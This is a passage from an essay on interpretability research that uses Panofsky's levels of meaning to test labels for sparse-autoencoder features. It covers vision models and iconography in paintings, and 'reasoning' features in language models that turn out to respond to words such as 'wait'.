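The controls rule out a single cue. The @ sign, a line of SVG code and a French sentence about eyes share no string, and the @ sign alone has no effect. A list of words would not explain the drawings, since the researchers had removed the words. But a fairly crude rule, such as "a small round shape after a larger one", might explain much of the SVG evidence. That rule would also fit the ears and nose that activated the eye feature.

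In Panofsky's scheme, recognising an eye belongs to pre-iconographical description, but it can still be difficult. A viewer needs to know how ASCII artists represent things to see an eye in an @ sign, and the eye feature seems to make some use of this knowledge of style. The error with the collar is the same kind as mistaking a corkscrew for Saint Bartholomew's knife.

An eye has conventional meaning when, for example, sailors in some places paint one on a boat to ward off harm. The study does not include such a case or report whether the feature responds to "the eye of a needle", which uses the word but does not refer to the organ.

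The feature depends on other parts of the drawing, which help to establish that a circle is an eye. This is not evidence that it responds to contextual meaning, such as whether a wink is friendly or conspiratorial on a particular occasion. To test for that, a researcher would have to keep the eye exactly the same and change the situation around it. Anthropic's researchers do not claim that the feature captures contextual meaning. They note that they worked mainly with concrete things, and ask whether the model has features for more abstract properties such as artistic style. They also ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

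### Recognising a smile and drawing one

The researchers call some of the features in the drawings "motor neuron" features, by analogy with the nerve cells that move muscles. These features make particular words more likely to come next and tend to be active just before them, while perceptual features respond to something in the text so far. In the ASCII face, a feature they labelled "say smile" was active before the characters that form the smile.

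A label such as "smile" doesn't show whether a feature helps the model draw smiles or only responds reliably to them. The researchers tested drawing separately. They gave the base model the SVG code of a yellow smiley, again without comments, and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face with the mouth slightly lower. When they steered negatively with the "say smile" feature, it drew a frown, and with about half as much negative steering it drew a straight mouth. The same feature also turned the smile of the ASCII face into a frown. Steering positively with "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and "say wrinkles" added wrinkles.

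This is better evidence for the label than most steering experiments provide. The researchers found the features from their activity on ordinary sentences about smiles or cats, then tested them on drawings. Steering the Morocco feature from Llama brought out words that began with the same letters, but here the model changed the curve of a mouth without writing "smile" anywhere, so the feature's effect cannot be limited to the word. The result still concerns the shape of a smile, not what anyone means by it. The researchers also found motor features more effective for steering than perceptual ones, so a failed steering experiment may not mean that a perceptual label is wrong.

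Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, had made a similar comparison with photographs. Daujotas trained an SAE on CLIP's representations of 1.4 million images and used an image generator to turn altered representations back into pictures. Google's Gemini then labelled each feature using the images that activated it and the change it made to a standard picture. A human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great, but judged only whether each label seemed to fit and did not test it on new images.

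### Sparse autoencoders on image models

More recent studies have used SAEs to look for features inside image models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. They found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but in a large image collection, pictures of lamps activated it most.

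The Argentine flag is a useful contrast because it shows that the feature doesn't respond to just any flag. A flag stands for a country only by convention, so this is some evidence that the feature reaches the second level. But Stevens and colleagues present only a few chosen images and don't report a success rate. Typographic attacks can make CLIP misclassify an image by adding written words to it, so they would also need to test the feature on a photograph of somewhere else with the word "Brazil" written on it.

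Their other main example is a CLIP feature for accidents. It responded to crashed cars and planes, in both photographs and cartoons, and also to damaged metal in general. It may therefore be responding to the surface appearance of damaged metal rather than to accidents. Pictures of scrap metal in a sculpture garden and of a person slipping on ice would help to test this. Stevens and colleagues did run causal tests, but on simpler features. Suppressing a feature for blue feathers changed the classification of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for sand in DINOv2 made a classifier label a beach as earth or water, with little effect on its labels for the rest of the picture. These results support labels for a colour and a material, but they are not evidence for or against the labels for Brazil and accidents.

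Even a label for an ordinary animal can be too broad. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, observe that a feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to its fur. To tell local features from global ones, they cut two overlapping crops from a picture, one shifted by a single patch. The overlapping patches are identical in both crops, so if the feature's activity moves among them, something other than their content must be responsible. For each of the five images that activate a feature most, Ro and colleagues compute

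EMD(M₁, M₂) / D

where M₁ and M₂ are maps of the feature's activity in the overlap, each scaled to add up to one. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least amount of shifting that would turn one map into the other, and D is the diagonal of the overlap. The average over the five images is the feature's contextual dependency score. Features with low scores mainly carried fine spatial detail, and those with high scores carried information about the scene as a whole. "Context" here means the rest of the picture and the patch's position in it. A high score would count against the idea that a "dog" feature only detects a patch of fur, but it would not show that the feature has anything to do with what the dog means.

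Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested labels by changing one thing at a time. They used an image editor to make pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, with the same bird, pose and background. They also removed single kinds of object, such as umbrellas, from busier scenes. An automatic classifier checked the edits, and people then checked them by hand. Beforehand, the researchers had matched each attribute with up to three SAE features that tended to be active when it was present. Their score for the bird pictures is

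Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the attribute they added, counting 1 if the group switches on and −1 if it switches off, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute they removed. Perfect features would score 2, and features that ignore the edit would score 0.

As the number of features in one common type of SAE grew, the features matched the bird attributes better in ordinary photographs but responded less reliably when the researchers changed only the attribute. Presumably some of the matches depended on things that usually accompany a spotted breast, such as the species or its habitat. An edited pair gives researchers an independent check, as the maid did for Panofsky, because they know exactly what has changed.

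Klotz and colleagues also tested their own score and several existing measures on an SAE with random weights, which has learned nothing. Their score fell almost to zero, but a popular measure of how similar a feature's top images are to one another hardly changed. Liu and colleagues sorted CLIP's attention heads partly by a measure of the same kind, so the results of suppressing the heads are better evidence for their case than the scores used to pick them out.

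In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the automatic labelling of text features to images. They divided each picture into sixteen squares and had one model caption each square. A language model then used the captions to label each feature and score the label by simulation, as Bills and colleagues had done for text. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the SAE, the image model and the dataset, and did not agree well with other common measures of interpretability. In a small survey, people's scores correlated with the language model's (0.62), but the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the uncertainty was large.

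The method also limits the possible labels. The captioning model had instructions to describe only the visual details of each square, such as textures, shapes and colours. For a feature that represents accidents, the labelling model would therefore receive descriptions of grey, shiny and crumpled squares, and its label would probably be about metal.

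## Saints and symbols in paintings: do vision models know the conventions?

Picture archives faced the labelling problem long before AI researchers did. One reader may ask for pictures of women, another for Saint Catherine and a third for martyrdom, and the same painting could suit all three. Cataloguers had to decide which of these labels to give a painting and what each label implies about it. Researchers who test vision models on art now use the resulting catalogues to train models and check their answers.

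### What a picture is of and what it is about

The Dutch art historian Henri van de Waal devised Iconclass, a catalogue that gives each subject a code. *Multimodal Search on Iconclass using Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (2023) describes it as the de facto standard for classifying artistic images. Its codes cover objects, such as animals and gods, and themes from the Bible and mythology. For example, 11F is the Virgin Mary and 11HH(CATHERINE) is Saint Catherine. The written description for Mary Magdalene lists attributes that may accompany her, including a book or scroll and a crown. Iconclass is largely a record of conventional meanings and, like any dictionary of symbols, it leaves the cataloguer to decide whether a woman with a book is Mary Magdalene or just a woman reading.

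In *Analyzing the Subject of a Picture* (1986), the librarian Sara Shatford turned Panofsky's levels into a rule for indexing. The cataloguer should separate what a picture is "of" in general, what it is "of" in particular, and what it is "about". *Categories for the Description of Works of Art*, a cataloguing standard from the Getty, illustrates a similar division with Jean-Antoine Houdon's statue of George Washington, which is of a man in general and of Washington in particular. It is about leadership, because Washington leans on a bundle of rods that signified the authority of Roman magistrates.

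A cataloguer identifies Saint Catherine by a convention, the wheel she is painted with, but identifies the sitter in a portrait from a record of who sat for it. A vision model might name the saint correctly without using the convention, if its training data included the same painting with its title.

Getty also tells cataloguers who are unsure to prefer a broad, accurate label to a specific, wrong one, such as "bird" instead of "goldfinch", and to add an interpretation only if scholarly opinion supports it. The same rule would suit feature labels, though Getty's guidelines do not discuss neural networks. By that standard, "damaged metal" is a safer label than "accidents" for the CLIP feature that responded to crashed cars.

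Early attempts to automate Iconclass show that a system can identify a subject without interpreting the picture. According to Jolivet, Terriel and Vidal-Gorène (2026), in *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations*, Banar and colleagues built a system in 2021 that used both the image and the title of each artwork. The titles were more useful than the images for choosing the Iconclass code.

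### Where CLIP finds a lily

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods for showing which parts of a painting CLIP links to a word such as "snake". CLIP scores how well images match captions, and each method produces a heat map for the word. Some methods trace how the score depends on CLIP's internal activity. Others hide parts of that activity or of the picture and measure the effect on the score. One, CLIP Surgery, modifies CLIP's processing to get a clearer map.

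The test used two collections of mostly religious art, ArtDL and IconArt, in which people had drawn boxes around figures and attributes. Schneider drew the tightest box around the largest hot area of each map and compared it with the human box by computing

area shared by the two boxes / total area that they cover

A map counted as correct if this ratio was at least 0.3. Schneider also chose the cut-off between hot and cold areas that gave each method its best score, so the results are somewhat generous. CLIP Surgery did best overall, but its success depended heavily on the size of the object.

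| Collection | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtDL | 52.3% | 20.7% | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| IconArt | 28.8% | 8.6% | 24.5% | 66.2% |

Grad-CAM, which Spratt had tried on paintings from the Metropolitan Museum, reached only 26.8% on ArtDL and 13.9% on IconArt. When Schneider required a ratio of at least 0.5, even CLIP Surgery fell to 30.2% and 14.8%.

The effect of size matters because painters often identify a saint by something small. Objects that filled no more than 1% of the picture counted as small, and they made up 46% of the objects in IconArt and 19% in ArtDL. Schneider also warns that common classes can hide failure on attributes. In ArtDL, faces make up 21.3% of the boxes and lilies 0.9% (about 35), so a method that missed every lily would lose less than one percentage point.

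A correct map for "lily" is evidence only that CLIP can find the flower, which is surface meaning. By convention, the flower helps to identify the Virgin or stands for her purity. A correct map for "Mary" doesn't show that CLIP knows this convention, since the map would cover her figure whether CLIP relied on the lily, her blue cloak or the composition. None of the maps identifies an internal feature that represents the convention.

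Schneider then asked 33 people, most with only introductory training in art history, to mark where they saw a given subject in seven artworks and rank the heat maps against their marks. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake, but 0.13 for "lustful" in a Dutch painting of a musician. Schneider concludes that agreement falls as concepts become more abstract or need more expertise, but people agreed more about the maps for "Virgin Mary" (0.52) than for "convex mirror" (0.39). Agreement can also be low because all seven maps are equally poor.

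The viewers also made iconographic mistakes. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked the women holding Christ's head and feet as the Virgin Mary, although Mary has his body in her lap. CLIP had trouble with "thief" in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, where a thief hangs on either side of Christ. Two methods weakly highlighted both men, while another highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider suggests that CLIP has no transferable concept of a thief, since the word covers masked burglars as well as the men crucified with Christ, whom viewers recognise mainly by their position. This is plausible, but an incoherent heat map could also mean that the information is present in a form the method can't locate.

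### Ten saints in three collections

Chat models that accept images can identify saints much more accurately than CLIP. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,864 images from ArtDL, 863 from an Iconclass test set and 718 from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. Each image had one correct answer from a list of ten saints, including the Virgin Mary.

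The researchers first gave the models only the saints' names, then the Iconclass descriptions, which list each saint's attributes, and finally the names with five example pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two chat models and the largest version of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP.

| Collection and model | Names | Descriptions | Names and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtDL: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 90 | 87 |
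| ArtDL: GPT-4o | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| ArtDL: SigLIP | 54 | 71 | 56 |
| Iconclass: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Iconclass: GPT-4o | 75 | 75 | 73 |
| Iconclass: SigLIP | 59 | 53 | 61 |
| Wikidata: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 45 | 47 |
| Wikidata: GPT-4o | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| Wikidata: SigLIP | 66 | 60 | 65 |

On ArtDL, Gemini scored higher than the 84% achieved by an older kind of image network that researchers had trained specifically on those saints. The descriptions made little difference to the chat models' scores. They raised SigLIP's score considerably on ArtDL but lowered it on the other two collections. The improvement on ArtDL doesn't clearly show that SigLIP knows the conventions, because the descriptions state them in words. SigLIP may have needed only to match "book" or "crown" with an object in the picture.

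The five examples usually had little effect on accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. Spinaci and colleagues had chosen them from the saints that were hardest for the models, and they suspect that badly chosen examples can mislead.

One test used 36 pairs of near-identical images, mostly one copy of a painting from ArtDL and another from Wikidata. Both copies show the same attributes, so a model that identifies saints by their attributes should give the same name for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 12 of the 36 pairs, and GPT-4o for nine or ten. Gemini correctly identified Saint Jerome in one copy of a painting but called him Saint Catherine in the other. With the Iconclass descriptions, the largest version of CLIP gave matching answers for 31 pairs, although its answers were often wrong.

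Spinaci and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to differences in image size. They also think the chat models had probably trained on ArtDL and the Iconclass set, which could explain the high scores there, though Wikidata's images are on the internet too. Batching is another possible cause, because GPT-4o received five images at a time and an answer could have been matched to the wrong picture. Whatever the cause, the ArtDL scores are weak evidence that the models apply a convention, because the models gave different answers for the same paintings elsewhere.

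These models are now old, and newer ones may well score higher and be more consistent. More recent work on medieval manuscripts still finds a gap between describing a picture and identifying its subject. Jolivet and colleagues used a thesaurus that separates descriptive terms, such as animals and buildings, from interpretative ones, such as named figures, stories and themes. Their best system of generative models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.500 on descriptive terms and 0.397 on interpretative ones. F1 combines the share of proposed labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system finds, and a perfect score is 1. Rarity may explain some of the difference, since nearly half of all terms appear in fewer than ten images.

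To choose among candidate labels, the system graded each one from 0 to 10 for visual evidence (v) and for how likely a cataloguer was to use it (u), then computed vu/100. The second grade is needed because cataloguers rarely list the hands and clothes that appear in almost every picture. So a model can improve its score by learning the conventions of cataloguing, without learning what a painter's symbols mean.

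### A mother with a dagger

In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas (2025) studied what models write about a picture when they have no list of answers to choose from. They showed 38 artworks to three small open models and asked eight questions about each, from what kind of artwork it was to whether it used a symbol to express emotion. The two researchers, one of them an art historian, judged the answers themselves.

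The models nearly always recognised the kind of artwork and usually described its contents well, but they did worst on symbols. They almost always answered that a symbol was present, so they had to name one, and they gave examples such as facial expressions, colours and wind-blown trees. Padó and Thomas object that these express emotion directly, whereas a symbol has a further meaning by convention. One model described a halo on the winged figure in Dürer's *Melencolia I*, which has none, perhaps because the engraving resembles religious images with halos.

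Delacroix's painting of Medea, who murders her children in the Greek myth, shows her holding them with a dagger in her hand. The largest of the three models described a tender scene of maternal love and did not mention the dagger. Padó and Thomas think that safety training may have discouraged it from mentioning violence, but they found similar mistakes in other pictures. They conclude that the models base deeper interpretations on simple surface patterns and their standard meanings. A woman holding children in a picture usually means maternal love, so the model gave the dictionary meaning. Delacroix's meaning depends on the dagger, the one object that contradicts this reading, much as the sword in Maffei's painting counted against identifying the woman as Salome.

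Some answers were better. The model that was best at symbols connected the cross and the crown of thorns with Christ's Passion, though it did not recognise the pietà, the traditional image of Mary mourning over his body. What a model had learned about particular pictures could also cause errors. The largest model mistook Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his more famous *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* and described a mixture of the two. The study shows that a model can produce the right standard meaning and still misread the picture, but 38 works, three small models and two judges are too few to establish how common these failures are. Larger models may avoid many of them.

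### Plum blossoms and spirit resonance

Saints and Greek myths belong to a tradition that European and American museums have documented heavily. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCA-BENCH*, extended the question to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art, among others. They collected 7,410 artworks with expert commentaries and based five levels of understanding explicitly on Panofsky:

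1. visual perception, such as colour and composition
2. technique and materials
3. symbols and stories
4. historical context
5. the ideas about art and culture that a work embodies.

For example, a model may recognise the flowers and ink wash in a painting of plum blossoms but miss that the blossoms stand for resilience in adversity, or that they belong to a Chinese tradition called the Four Gentlemen. The highest level would include aesthetic ideas such as *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance".

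In a pilot, five models wrote commentaries on 336 works from seven traditions. Yu and colleagues listed the points that a commentary on each tradition might cover and measured the percentage that each model mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89% of the points at the two lower levels and 58% at the three higher ones. The other models had gaps of 31 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, covering 87% of the points at the lower levels and 47% at the higher ones.

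These figures come from matching keywords, which is a weak test of understanding. A model can get credit for naming *qiyun shengdong* without explaining where the brushwork shows it, and Yu and colleagues list this as a common error. Experts who reviewed the matches accepted 78% of them. Part of the gap would also appear in human writing, since the experts' own commentaries covered at least 93% of the lower points but only 70 to 89% of the higher ones. The other errors Yu and colleagues describe are better evidence of missing knowledge. For instance, models confused Persian with Mughal miniatures and applied seventeenth-century ideas about vanity to a sixteenth-century still life. In a separate test, adding expert commentaries to the prompt as examples lowered the scores of most models.

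More recent work suggests that models describe the type of an object better than the object itself. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, had five models describe 374 museum objects and an image generator redraw each object from the description alone. Another model recognised the recorded culture in 55 to 59% of the redrawn images, depending on which model had written the description, compared with 52% of the original photographs. But it identified the specific object in only 0.5% of the redrawn images. In Shatford's terms, the descriptions kept what the object was "of" in general but lost most of what it was "of" in particular.

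That last figure needs context, because the model also identified the specific object in only 2.7% of the photographs. A comparison with museum texts is more informative. Curators' descriptions pointed to a particular object in 33% of cases, compared with 8 to 13% for the models' descriptions. Results also differed by region. The recognising model identified the culture in 80% of the photographs of East Asian objects but only 25% of the photographs of objects from the Americas, often because it mistook American works for European ones.

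### Labels for brushwork, forests and Rococo women

All these studies score a model's output. A model could name Saint Catherine correctly without a single feature for her, since the information might be spread over many features that also serve other purposes. It could also have a feature that separates Catherine from other women and still give the wrong answer, if later processing does not use it.

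Researchers have begun to label the features that models use on art, though mostly to study style. Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, worked with two open models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, and a team of art historians that included Spratt. They cut paintings and photographs of buildings into sixteen patches each and had a model name the style of every patch. They recorded the model's activations as it began its answer and arranged them as the columns of a table Z. They then looked for two smaller tables, U and V, that minimise

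‖Z − UV‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of V)

where no entry of V can be negative. Each column of U is a direction, and V contains the strength of each direction on each patch. Like an SAE, this rewrites the activations as combinations of a few features, which the researchers call concepts. They obtained 128 features from patches.

Six art historians labelled the 128 features, with three labelling each feature from the 24 patches that activated it most. The majority judged 93 features (73%) to be at least moderately coherent. Most were united by content, such as trees, or by form, such as dense crosshatching in a black-and-white engraving. Some combined content and form with a style, such as one whose top patches were all Rococo and mostly showed details of women. Language models also produced labels, and the best method had a model summarise descriptions of the top patches. Judging against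 the art historians' labels, GPT-5.4 chose these labels over those from other methods in 92% of comparisons. Even the human labels are based only on the strongest examples, which can mislead, as they did with BERT.

A probe given only the features' strengths predicted which style Qwen3 would name for a patch with up to 95% accuracy. When the researchers blurred the four patches of a painting most strongly associated with its style, the model's probability for the correct style fell further than when they blurred random patches. Blurring removes part of the picture and not a feature, but changing the activations directly along the features' directions also had effects that matched the probe. These results are evidence that the features influence the answer, though they don't establish that each label is correct.

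The art historians then judged features for 50 artworks, without knowing which features the model had associated with each work and which the researchers had added at random. They considered 71% of the associated features relevant to the model's choice of style, compared with under 10% of the random ones. Some disagreements were about content, such as forests, which the model associated with Romanticism much more strongly than the art historians did. Romantic artists often painted forests, but a forest alone doesn't make a painting Romantic, so the model seems to use forests as a cue for the style. Another feature responded mainly to Gustave Doré's illustrations of Dante. The model used it when it correctly classified a Rossetti painting as Romantic and when it misclassified a Northern Renaissance painting as Baroque.

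Panda, Fein and colleagues (2025), in *LouvreSAE*, trained an SAE on the internal activity of image-generating models. They reported features for brushwork, texture, colour palette, subject matter and composition. They combined features into a profile of a style, using a few reference pictures, and steered the generator with it. This matched or beat existing methods on standard measures of style and was 1.7 to 20 times faster. The steering is causal evidence that the features affect how a picture looks, but it doesn't show whether any of them represents what the things in the picture stand for.

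Most of the labels in both studies describe surface meaning or the visual form beneath it. The label "Rococo" is harder to classify. Art historians have to learn the category, but a Rococo painting does not symbolize the Rococo the way a wheel symbolizes Saint Catherine. Panofsky used the history of style to correct descriptions of what a picture shows, and a feature for a style might help a model in the same way. A historian could also treat the style as a symptom of its period, which would be unintended contextual meaning, but a feature can detect the style without representing what it reveals about the period.

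Neither study reports testing whether a feature carries a symbol's conventional meaning. ArtDL would be a good place to start, since it marks both saints and attributes such as the ointment jar. A researcher could remove the jar from pictures of Mary Magdalene and paint it into the hands of other women, then record which features respond and whether the model's answer changes when they do.

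## Features labelled "reasoning" that respond to words such as "wait"

Researchers have tested whether features labelled "reasoning" respond to reasoning or to words associated with it, by inserting words such as "wait" into text that contains no reasoning. Similarly, a painter could separate Mary Magdalene's jar from the saint by painting it in another woman's hands.

Many recent language models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it for another, which researchers call backtracking. A model that has found a mistake often writes "Wait" or "Hmm" before it starts again, but the word and the backtracking can each occur without the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to wait by the entrance, which involves no change of plan. They contrast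 it with a remark that the route is blocked and the group should go back and try another, which changes the plan without using the word "wait".

### Finding features by contrast

The usual search for a reasoning feature starts with two collections of text, one of worked-out answers and one of bare answers or ordinary prose. The researcher runs the model on both and keeps the SAE features whose activity differs most. A common measure is Cohen's d:

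d = (average activity on reasoning text − average activity on other text) / s

where s is the typical spread of activity within each collection. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The weakness of the method is that worked-out answers also differ from other text in vocabulary and style.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which first circulated in 2025, began with the vocabulary itself. They looked for words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often in its working than reference solutions to the same problems did, and discarded those that are common in books. They settled on ten words of the kind that express uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively"). Then they scored the 65,536 features of an SAE for a smaller model derived from R1:

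ReasonScore = p·H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all the SAE's activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and q is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words. The researchers examined the 200 top-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to follow uncertainty, exploration or reflection. A feature that detected only these ten words would score very well, so a high score is not evidence that a feature detects anything else.

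In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared solutions to 100 maths problems written in words with the same solutions written in symbols. They ranked features by the size of the difference between the two versions, in either direction. This ranking removed features for commas and other things that both versions contain, but it would also remove any feature that tracked the reasoning equally well in both. The remaining features had labels such as "numeric expressions and mathematical components".

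In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found steering directions for reasoning behaviours without using an SAE. They had GPT-4o mark the places in 500 chains of thought where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations at the marked places and subtracted the average over all the data to get a direction. They gave GPT-4o a definition of backtracking rather than a list of words, but the passages it marked would still contain the usual words, such as "wait".

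### Longer working and higher scores

Venhoff and colleagues found that adding the backtracking direction made models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Li and colleagues reported higher accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons, by one to five percentage points. The largest gain came on the same collection that they had taken 100 problems from to find the features.

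Galichin and colleagues first steered with each of their 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers then ran further tests on the nine best features and one that shortened the working. With one of these features, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 66.7%. This is a gain of four problems out of 30, and it is the best result from several features. Another feature lengthened the working on MATH-500 by 20.5%, while accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.0%. Longer working does not fully explain the gains, because the feature that did best on AIME made the working slightly shorter.

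Even a large and repeatable gain wouldn't show that the label is correct. A reasoning model that has just written "Wait" tends to check its work, so a feature that only made the word more likely could lead to more checking, and perhaps to better answers, without representing anything about reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when a model proposed an answer in the middle of its working, the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar at least half the time, compared with about 2% of the time or less after a final answer. The study uses the probability of such a word to measure how firmly the model is committed to its answer. It found that a direction for confidence could shift this probability, although that direction was almost at right angles to its direction for commitment. A change in how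 often a model writes "Wait" therefore doesn't identify the internal state that caused it.

There is also evidence that steering can work without promoting the words directly. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes directions taken from a model before its training in reasoning. These directions did not align with the model's output directions for backtracking words, yet adding them made the reasoning version of the model backtrack. Directions from later layers did promote the words, but they were less effective. Although these were steering directions, not SAE features, they are evidence against the idea that everything labelled "reasoning" must work by directly promoting "wait".

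As a further argument, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on a base model and on its reasoning version, and looked for their 46 features in each. They found none in the base model with ordinary text, 4% after training its SAE further on reasoning text, and 51 to 60% with both the reasoning model and reasoning text. However, training in reasoning may change how a model represents a word that it now uses to begin a new attempt, so a detector for "wait" or "perhaps" in the reasoning model might have no match in the base model, even though both models processed these words. The matching rule also required the two directions to be very similar, so a feature that had only shifted would have counted as missing.

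### Three conditions for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to prove such labels wrong. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It does not respond to other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
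3. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

The contrast method tests only the first condition, so Ma and colleagues used it to find candidates and then tested the other two. They studied six open models in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning texts or feature-ranking method. They included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. The reasoning texts were either difficult maths problems with full working or general questions with written-out reasoning, and the other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut all the texts into passages of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, and took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d.

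The choice of reasoning text strongly affected which features were found. In the Gemma 3 models, the maths problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features at any one layer. Models may use different features for different kinds of reasoning, or many of the candidates may track the style of a particular dataset.

### Three words in an unrelated passage

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens, usually three, into each of 500 passages from the Pile and measured how much the feature's activity rose. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them and inserting short phrases, and counted the one with the largest effect. The table gives the results for the 14 main configurations.

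| Effect of the inserted words | Share of the 100 candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 10–55% |

Together, the first three rows account for 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. In three further models the share was as low as 43%. These totals include small effects, which are far too weak to show that a feature is a word detector. Large effects are stronger evidence, and they account for an average of about 44% of candidates across the main configurations.

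Ma and colleagues also compared levels of activity in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at the layer where the inserted words had affected the fewest features. The median was 26 on ordinary passages, 69 after the insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted words account for less than half of the difference. They appear to account for nearly all of it in the averages, which were 417, 550 and 558, but a few very active features can dominate an average.

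A feature that responds to the inserted words may also respond to reasoning. It might be active both on "wait" and on a change of plan that doesn't use the word, much as the Spider-Man neuron responded to both the written word and the costume. It would then fail the second condition, and "reasoning" would be a misleading label, but it would still carry some information about reasoning.

### "First, I need to" remove the core of an apple

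Many of the remaining candidates might have depended on longer patterns that three tokens could not reproduce, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini received each feature's top tokens and several passages that activated it, and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that avoided the pattern. The researchers ran each passage through the model under study. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activity on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

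The researchers applied this procedure to 248 features. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. None of the 117 features they tested in the three further models qualified either.

One feature in the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was active on "I" in "First, I need to". It was also strongly active on a passage about removing the core of an apple and another about catching one's breath after running from the subway. Another feature had seemed to respond to the planning of a calculation. In one of its original passages, the model was dividing 17 sweets between two children and wrote that it could not give anyone half a sweet. The feature was inactive on a paraphrase with the same division and remainder but without "I should" or "I need to".

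Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning, someone works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. That is a simple inference, so the feature's activity there is hardly a mistake. In another case, the original text planned how to approach a question about AI ethics, and the paraphrase stated that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. The paraphrase kept the topic but not the planning, so a feature for planning should be inactive on it. Readers can judge these cases because Ma and colleagues publish Gemini's explanations and counterexamples for one configuration. For the other configurations, readers have to rely on Gemini's judgement of what counts as reasoning.

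The procedure was also strict, because Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases and needed only three that failed to activate the feature. A feature that responded to most reasoning could therefore still be rejected. Ma and colleagues do not report how often each feature was right. The exceptions were probably not very rare, since three quarters of the searches on 153 of the features ended within two rounds. But Gemini was looking for exceptions, so its success rate does not measure how often a feature would be wrong on a representative sample of texts.

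Like a crossed test, the second and third conditions cover the cue without the concept and the concept without the cue, but the procedure gives a verdict instead of a percentage. "None of 248" means that Gemini rejected the label "reasoning" for every feature it examined, though some of those features may still be useful for finding reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also steered the 12-billion-parameter model with its three top candidates, using AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

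| | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
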